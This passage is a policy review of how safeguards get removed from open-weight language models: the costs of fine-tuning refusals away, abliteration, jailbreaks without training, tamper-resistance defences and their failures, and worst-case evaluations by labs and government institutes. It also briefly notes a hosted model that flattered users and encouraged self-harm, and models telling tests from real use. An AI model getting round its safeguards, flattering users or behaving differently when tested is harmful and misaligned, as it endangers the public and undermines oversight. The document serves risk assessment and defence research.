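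The participants had one to three hours to question two models side by side. One was the ordinary Llama 2-Chat 70B, which the paper confusingly calls "Base". The other was Spicyboros, a version of Llama 2 70B that its developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning to be uncensored. It is unclear from the paper whether they started from Meta's chat model or its base model, so Spicyboros may be uncensored without having had refusals removed. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 more to train it on virology papers with LoRA, but this made no appreciable difference to its accuracy or abilities.

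The participants, who were imitating terrorists, had instructions to make their evil intentions obvious in every request. The researchers wanted to learn about future models with near-perfect refusals, and Llama 2-Chat, though imperfect, reliably refused requests that blatant. It therefore represented a well-protected future model, and Spicyboros represented the same model after someone had removed the protection.

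Eleven of the 17 kept strictly to these instructions. In their conversations, Llama 2-Chat almost always refused, while Spicyboros nearly always tried to help, although it often mentioned law and ethics first. All but one of the 17 found Spicyboros much more helpful. Nobody obtained everything needed for a complete plan, but one person came very close. The researchers then asked Spicyboros the missing questions themselves, and it could answer each one. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Participants who could not do so wasted a lot of time on invented references and false facts.

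Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of sufficiently capable future models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good their safeguards are. They recommended laws making developers liable for misuse that causes more than a set level of damage.

The hackathon supports half of this conclusion. It clearly showed, on the subject that worried people most, that an altered model will help where the original refuses. It did not measure how much this help added, because no group tried the same task with only the internet. Gopal and colleagues write that online resources and scientific papers contain enough information to map out several routes, and they built their scoring checklist from such routes. Kapoor and colleagues likewise object that the accurate information the model produced was already public. The 30-minute estimate is also less alarming than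 it sounds, since a person who can tell which of the model's answers are wrong already knows a good deal. The participants only made plans, so the exercise couldn't test whether any of them could have carried one out.

### Tests with a comparison group

In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest that included the missing comparison with internet access alone. Small teams spent several weeks planning a fictional biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Kapoor and colleagues cite this study and a 2024 study by Patwardhan and colleagues as finding that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for such attacks, compared with the internet.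 They add that information may not be the main obstacle.

The RAND result fits what Zuckerberg said at the forum, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Each group had only a handful of teams, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Like the hackathon, it produced only written plans. It also did not compare a model with a version of the same model stripped of its refusals, so it provides little evidence of how much help the refusals had been blocking.

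Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) addressed the question with a laboratory experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus, using harmless stand-ins. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no laboratory instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

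The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but because only nine people succeeded, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the model group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range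 from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because much of the work is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task than those who used them less. The models' suggestions for one of the other core tasks were often wrong, and a novice is unlikely to notice the errors.

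Hong and colleagues report that the models in their trial "did not have safety classifiers enabled". These classifiers are separate filters, so turning them off leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the paper does not describe any fine-tuning to remove the refusals trained into those weights. The trial was therefore less restricted than ordinary use, but it did not test models whose refusals had been removed. It also had no group using fully safeguarded models, so it can't show what the classifiers would have prevented.

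The trial was also too small, given how few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with language models, but at the actual rates they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer systems make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the work and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

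For Llama 2, the trial supports Zuckerberg's side of the exchange. The models tested were two years newer and far more capable, and they gave novices a modest advantage at most, so Llama 2 with its refusals removed is unlikely to have helped more. But Lermen and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models, and a trial of mid-2025 systems can't show how much help a much stronger model would give.

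### Executive Order 14110 and the NTIA report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Its section on open weights cites substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, and its only example of a risk is "the removal of safeguards within the model". The order also defined a model with certain hazardous abilities as potentially dangerous even if its developer had added technical safeguards to stop people from using those abilities.

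This is close to what Lermen and colleagues recommended, but it is not evidence that their work or the other October papers influenced the White House. The BadLlama paper came out a day after the signing, and the idea was older than any of the October results. Henderson and colleagues had warned about fine-tuning in 2022, and Harris had described a stripped Llama 2 to senators in September.

The order would have had little direct effect on a model like Llama 2. It required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest Llama 2, that is

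6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³,

or about 120 times less than the threshold.

Biden directed the Department of Commerce to report to him on the benefits and risks of open weights, but imposed no restrictions on them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, published the report in July 2024. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the weights of models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. In the meantime, it wanted the government to collect evidence about open-weight models, evaluate it against set thresholds, and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to the weights.

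NTIA assessed how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed models and existing technology, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. Its recommendation is compatible with the October results, because a government can accept that anyone can remove a model's refusals and still decide that the model is not dangerous enough to restrict. But that decision has to be based on what the model can do without its refusals, so the monitoring NTIA proposed would have needed to include tests of models with their refusals removed to be of much use.

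President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. NTIA's report was only advice, so he had no need to repeal it. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable US framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models, although voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks could apply to them. That month, the White House published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models and gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

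## 2024 to 2026: removal gets cheaper, and attempts to make safeguards last

In July 2024, the month NTIA advised against restricting the open-weight models then available, Volkov of Palisade Research reported in *Badllama 3* that he had removed refusals from Meta's newer Llama 3 for less than $0.50 for the 8B model and less than $2.50 for the 70B. By then other researchers were trying to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. Two early ones did badly when outsiders tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training has worked better, but it limits what the model knows and doesn't make its refusals harder to remove.

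### The cost of altering Llama 3

The two prices are for renting one data-centre graphics card for 5 and 45 minutes. The paper's abstract gives shorter times, 1 and 30 minutes, without prices. Volkov also altered the 8B model in half an hour on a free Google computing service. The resulting adapter was under 100 MB, so it was easy to share. Most people would not have needed to train anything, because someone published a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with refusals removed within 20 days.

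The prices of $2.50 and $0.50 are not directly comparable with the $200 limit of the 2023 studies, so the apparent 80-fold and 400-fold falls are misleading. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues reported was an upper limit for three models and included generating the training examples, whereas Volkov reused existing examples and paid only for the final runs. The models also differ, and the 8B Llama 3 is smaller than the 13B Llama 2-Chat that Gade and colleagues altered.

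Computing time for models of similar size gives a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues reported using one GPU-hour in October 2023, and Volkov's 8B run took a twelfth of that. At the $1.50 per GPU-hour that Gade and colleagues assumed, the cost fell from $1.50 to about 13 cents. The comparison is still rough because Yang and colleagues changed every weight using 100 examples, while Volkov trained an adapter on thousands.

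Volkov describes a steeper decline, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. His starting point is doubtful. He took the 24 GPU-hours that the Stanford team had spent on the 7B Alpaca and scaled them up to a 65B model:

24 × 65/7 ≈ 223.

Alpaca, from 2023, was trained to turn a base model into a chat model, which is a different task from removing refusals. His figure for 2023 comes from the BadLlama team and omits the single hour that Yang and colleagues reported in the same month. So the cost fell, but from a lower level than his figures suggest. Part of the saving came from faster general-purpose fine-tuning software, which would have appeared even if nobody had been working on refusals. It is also hard to imagine an attacker who would have been deterred by $200 but not by $2.50.

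Volkov measured success with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and a classifier that judged whether each answer attempted the requested task. The altered 70B model attempted 96% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, up from 7% for the original, and all of the requests about cybercrime, up from 39%. Volkov acknowledges that this measure counts attempts regardless of quality, so malware that did not run could still count as a success.

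HarmBench checks whether answers are correct only in its copyright category, where an answer must reproduce the protected text to count. The original 70B model scored 33% in that category and the altered one 32%, so removing the refusals didn't improve the score. This result can't be extended to weapons or hacking, because reciting a text is an unusual skill.

On six shortened exam-style tests, most of the altered models' scores moved by less than three points. Mathematics was the main exception, falling from 92% to 87% in the 70B model and from 76% to 68% in the 8B one. Volkov also tested versions of Llama 3 whose refusals other researchers had removed without training, and these complied about as often. He judged the quality of the harmful answers only by eye. The July paper lacks a systematic comparison with the original model and evaluations that others could reproduce, both of which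 he promised for a version planned for 12 August 2024.

### Training a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build it into the 8B Llama 3 with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Like the earlier work on self-destructing models, TAR simulates tampering attacks during training, but on a model well over a thousand times larger.

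The researchers first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, which did not need to be durable. They then rehearsed attacks of 64 steps, or weight updates, on copies of the model, and after each rehearsal adjusted the original weights to reduce

λ₁ × (average of L_TR over the attacked copies) + λ₂ × L_retain.

L_TR is low when the attacked copies still do badly on the dangerous material, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts.

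The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a language model, the error shot up for the first few steps of the attack and then came down again. They therefore trained for uncertainty, which they measured as entropy:

−Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the probability the model gives to each possible next word w. Between two words, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 split only 0.06. A copy with high entropy on dangerous text is close to guessing each word, and with this goal the rehearsed attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

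For the main test, the researchers used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not dangerous themselves, and guessing gives a score of 25%. The researchers then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on the model, most of them 500 steps long. The last column of the table shows scores on MMLU, the exam-style test, excluding the subjects related to each domain.

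| Domain | Original Llama 3 | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | Other subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On these averages TAR did far better than the alternatives. After the same attacks, models protected by four other methods scored between 61% and 66% on biosecurity, most of the way back to the original model's score. But TAR also lowered the model's scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The fine-tuning of October 2023, the kind of attack TAR was meant to stop, had lowered Llama 2-Chat's scores by about a point at most on average.

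Tamirisa and colleagues also made a version of TAR to protect refusals, the concern of the 2023 studies, rather than knowledge. It was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for Llama 3 with its ordinary refusal training. (The 63.9% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

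### Independent tests of the durability claims

In December 2024 Qi, Wei and colleagues published new tests of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One of the group, Peter Henderson, had helped to invent self-destructing models, so the group was not hostile to the idea of durable safeguards. They tested the models that the defences' developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed their defences could withstand.

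Rosati and colleagues used a method called RepNoise to train Llama 2-Chat 7B so that its internal processing of harmful questions and answers resembled random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the same attacks five times each, with different randomness in each run. At two of the three settings, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2-Chat given the same fine-tuning. The published results were accurate for a single run, but an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning.

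TAR failed in a similar way, though the re-test covered only the version that restricts biological knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. In repeated runs, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once, not far below the original model's score. Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more consistently.

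Training on harmless data also undid both defences. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its biosecurity score after training on text that its developers had chosen as material the model should keep. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that if a model had lost some knowledge, training on text without that knowledge could not bring it back. So both defences probably hid the information but left it in the weights.

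They found a further sign of this in the first released version of TAR. Without any further training, it scored about 25% on questions in the usual test format and over 45% on the same questions sent as a chat message. The gap may partly reflect guesswork, because a later study found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Picking the longest answer can't account for the scores above 60%. A second version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it overreacted to harmless biology questions. It also lost more general ability than the original tests had detected, and it answered some harmful requests that the unprotected Llama 3 would have refused.

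Qi, Wei and colleagues also objected to how the original paper averaged its results over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on one method with the same data, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 29.7%. That would look like a success, even though an attacker needs only one of the two that worked. An early version of the paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later one, which cites the re-test, claims resistance to only hundreds.

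### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

If later training only hides knowledge, a developer might do better never to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

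To find the text, they drew up a list of technical terms and searched the whole training collection for documents containing at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed every match, about 8% of the documents. With a milder filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

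Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest Llama 2, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, roughly a quarter as many as Llama 2. The researchers improved the WMDP biology test by dropping questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a second, harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

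The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific documents, about 300 million tokens, for up to 10,000 steps, twice with full-parameter training and twice with LoRA. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues described their safeguard as more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after pretraining. They mainly compared it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. They left out TAR because they considered it compute-intensive and unreliable, so the two approaches have not been tested side by side.

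The filtered models also passed the check that RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the filtered subjects. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. TAR had done much worse at preserving these abilities. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak for their size even without filtering, and they acknowledge that removing so many documents may have effects that standard tests miss. A developer also has to choose the filter before pretraining starts. Applying one to a finished model like Llama 2 would mean paying to pretrain the model again.

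The team also added documents with false information about the same subjects, hoping to strengthen the effect. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models learned to guess better from text that merely sounded like biology.

### Missing knowledge and willingness to answer

The filtered models had no safety fine-tuning, so they had no refusals to remove. They failed on dangerous questions because they lacked the information needed to answer them. The kind of fine-tuning Lermen and colleagues used could make such a model answer every question about a pathogen, but its answers would be wrong. In FAR.AI's formula for dangerous capability, filtering lowers accuracy but not compliance.

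Filtering training data works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of the documents. Agreeing to a request doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model learns to be obliging, rude or threatening from ordinary writing of every kind, and no filter could remove all of that writing and leave a useful model. Filtering out virology therefore does little to stop someone who wants scam emails or abusive messages.

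Experiments on toxic text support the distinction. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data and then given safety fine-tuning were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from the first study, the filtered models were not consistently more resistant. One proposed explanation is that a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it, which is close to Meta's reason for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's training data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this explanation applies to general tendencies but not to specialist knowledge.

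A filtered model can also use information that a user supplies. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, their filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the supplied passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. The weakness may matter less than it appears to, since a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. It matters more if the model can search by itself and explain what it finds.

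Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar overall view in their survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They report that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and that it does not reliably protect refusals or remove narrower topics. They cite one study that found a filter ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate knowledge that attackers and defenders share, as in computer security. The survey shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, so it doesn't independently confirm that paper's result.

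### Claims with a stated limit

Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with published weights, given enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make the job more laborious. Tamirisa and colleagues had excluded attackers who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining, because they could train an unprotected model instead.

The claim that a safeguard "cannot be removed" is therefore false if it covers any amount of training. If it covers only a limited amount, whoever makes the claim needs to state the limit. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare the problem with how safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A laboratory can test this because the rating covers only that time and those tools.

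For a language model, a claim of this kind has the form

s(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack a in A,

where θ is the released model, a(θ) is the model after the attack, s is its score on the dangerous task, τ is the highest score the developer considers acceptable, and A is the set of attacks the claim covers. Anyone can run attacks from A and compare the results with τ, and one clear success refutes the claim. An average over A is not a substitute, since an attacker will use whichever attack works best. If A includes every possible change to the weights, even those that nobody has thought of, no series of tests can show that the claim is true.

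TAR's developers published their model, named the attacks and said the defence could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. This allowed Qi, Wei and colleagues to test the claim and show that attacks of 1,000 steps broke the defence. But attacks of equal length had very different results depending on their settings and on chance, so a useful claim also has to state which methods and data the developer tried, and how often.

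A defence can meet its stated limit and still fail in practice, because an attacker can choose something outside A. In 2026 *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reported tests of defences designed to survive harmful fine-tuning. Two simple attacks without any training raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the case. The paper concludes that these defences are still shallow, as the safety training of Llama 2-Chat had been, and that evaluations should cover more than fine-tuning.

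A stated limit does make it possible to estimate an attack's cost. Each of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, or 34 GPU-hours. That computing would cost $51 at the price Gade and colleagues used, or $170 at $5 an hour, still within the $200 limit of 2023. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more. They expect the training data to be the greater obstacle. Removing refusals took a hundred examples that a language model could write, but teaching a model a science it doesn't know takes a large collection of accurate documents. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that attackers might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on their own collection. Nobody has yet measured how good such a collection would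 have to be.

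## 2025 and 2026: developers and governments assess models without their refusals

Developers of open-weight models usually tested the version they were about to publish by giving it harmful requests, and reported how often it refused as evidence of safety. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues) called this a key flaw, because determined attackers can fine-tune a model after downloading it. The paper cited the shadow alignment study as part of its evidence. Over the next year, some developers and government institutes began to measure what models could do without their refusals.

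A model can score very differently with and without its refusals. One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero as released because it refused every question, so that score did not measure its ability. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and gave it more practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

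In the notation used earlier for durability claims, testing the released model measures s(θ), its score on a dangerous task. A worst-case test tries to estimate

max s(a(θ)) over every attack a that an attacker could afford.

Researchers can try only some of these attacks, so even in a careful worst-case study, the best score they reach may be lower than the score an attacker could achieve.

### FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit

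In July 2025 FAR.AI published free software for comparing a model with and without its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the software removes refusals. The first is fine-tuning on a supplied set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second, refusal ablation, requires no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

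The toolkit measures accuracy and compliance, which FAR.AI multiplies together to calculate dangerous capability. It measures accuracy with WMDP, the test used to evaluate TAR. Models rarely refuse WMDP's harmless questions, and the software checks only which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. To measure compliance, the toolkit uses 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote these questions, and another judges whether each answer complies. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred to mark answers to dangerous questions against expert solutions, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

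An example with invented numbers shows why the intact model can be misleading. Suppose a small model answers 50% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 4% of the dangerous requests. A larger model answers 80% correctly but has better safety training and complies with only 2%. Their scores are

0.50 × 0.04 = 0.020 and 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016,

so the larger model looks slightly safer. If someone removes the refusals and both models then comply with 95% of the requests, the scores become

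0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760.

The safety gap is therefore 0.455 for the small model and 0.744 for the large one.

Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, though the 70B model complied much more often. The altered models complied with up to 95%. The combined score stayed below 0.05 for most of the intact models, whatever their size, but rose with size once the refusals were removed. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the gap in combined score between intact and altered versions also widened with size.

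The altered models already complied almost as often as possible, so most of the score's growth with model size must come from accuracy. The largest model's accuracy is only about 1.5 times the smallest's, but the real difference in knowledge is probably greater, because the smallest model's 55% is not far above the 46% that anyone can score by always choosing the longest answer. The five models also come from three successive releases, so size isn't the only difference between them. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score would exaggerate the danger if models were worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP.

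In tests with the toolkit, a language model also typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy showed no similar decline. The 2023 studies could easily have missed this loss of quality. Lermen and colleagues, for example, used only multiple-choice tests to check the general ability of their altered 70B model. Refusal ablation caused little or no loss of quality, which may help explain why models made by editing the weights directly have become so common.

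### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues considered a much richer attacker than those in the 2023 studies. This attacker had a skilled team, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researchers played this role by applying the company's most effective reinforcement-learning methods to a nearly finished version of the 120B model.

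They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it specialist questions and practice in searching the web. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a practice system or program to find hidden text.

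The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a leading OpenAI model whose weights are private. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals and added three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

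The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology comparison, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding web browsing. This suggests that an attacker with much less than a million dollars could have achieved a good part of that improvement.

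The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity test, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

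The study also helps explain why Casper and colleagues list gpt-oss as a case in which filtering the training data was ineffective. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant documents, which is a much stronger measure than halving a model's exposure to a subject.

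#### The release decision and METR's review

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add at most slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the estimate of marginal risk depended on how dangerous the existing models could become, and the researchers did not measure that. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple. They also warn that a series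 of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added only a little.

Outside reviewers had some influence on the study, within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI asked for suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the methods and early results and made 17 recommendations. In an appendix to its description of the model, OpenAI listed the outside recommendations it had implemented and those it had not. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, and OpenAI itself judged whether the risk was acceptable.

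That judgement was final, as it would not have been for a hosted model. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

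The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It also measured how well the model's safeguards resisted jailbreaks, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards regardless of how well they resist jailbreaks. A good result on the jailbreak test would therefore be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

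A month later CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to exploit software flaws or attack networks. The agencies also switched off the separate safeguards around the closed US models to measure those models' full capabilities.

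In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Even without refusals, Kimi K3 did worse than the leading models. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

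Another test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than attacking a well-run network.

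These tests were independent of the developer, unlike OpenAI's study, but they estimated the worst case less thoroughly. The agencies call the evaluation preliminary. They ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they do not report fine-tuning it to improve its hacking. An attacker who did this might get better results. According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since published the weights, so others can now try this fine-tuning.

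### Two 2026 reviews of removable safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the risks of advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. It found that testing models before release had become harder, partly because models could more often tell a test from real use. This makes any safety evaluation less certain, including one of a model with its refusals removed.

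According to the summary in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Bengio and colleagues gave open-weight models a mixed assessment. They wrote that the benefits of openness might outweigh the added risk. They considered tamper-resistant training promising but difficult to make robust. They also found it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

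In their technical survey, Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. This is consistent with the 3,471 that 10a Labs counted under its broader definition. Such counts show that altered models are easy to find, but not how many people use them, for what purpose, or whether they get any help from them that a search engine would not give.

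Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is much stronger evidence of harm than a refusal rate, but it can't be used to estimate how much a text model would help someone build a weapon.

The two reviews broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. Casper was in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio, who chaired it, co-wrote the technical survey.

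### The April 2026 briefing for US House members

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried models without refusals at a closed-door briefing. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology and Education Center (NCITE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the briefing with the House Committee on Homeland Security. The committee reprinted Politico's account as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

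The aim was to show how easily extremists and other attackers could use such models. NCITE's researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington. The model with its safeguards refused. The other gave step-by-step instructions because it was "abliterated", a common term for a model whose refusal mechanism has been disabled. Members could also ask questions themselves. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said he had asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Andy Ogles, stressed that most of the tools were easy to obtain.

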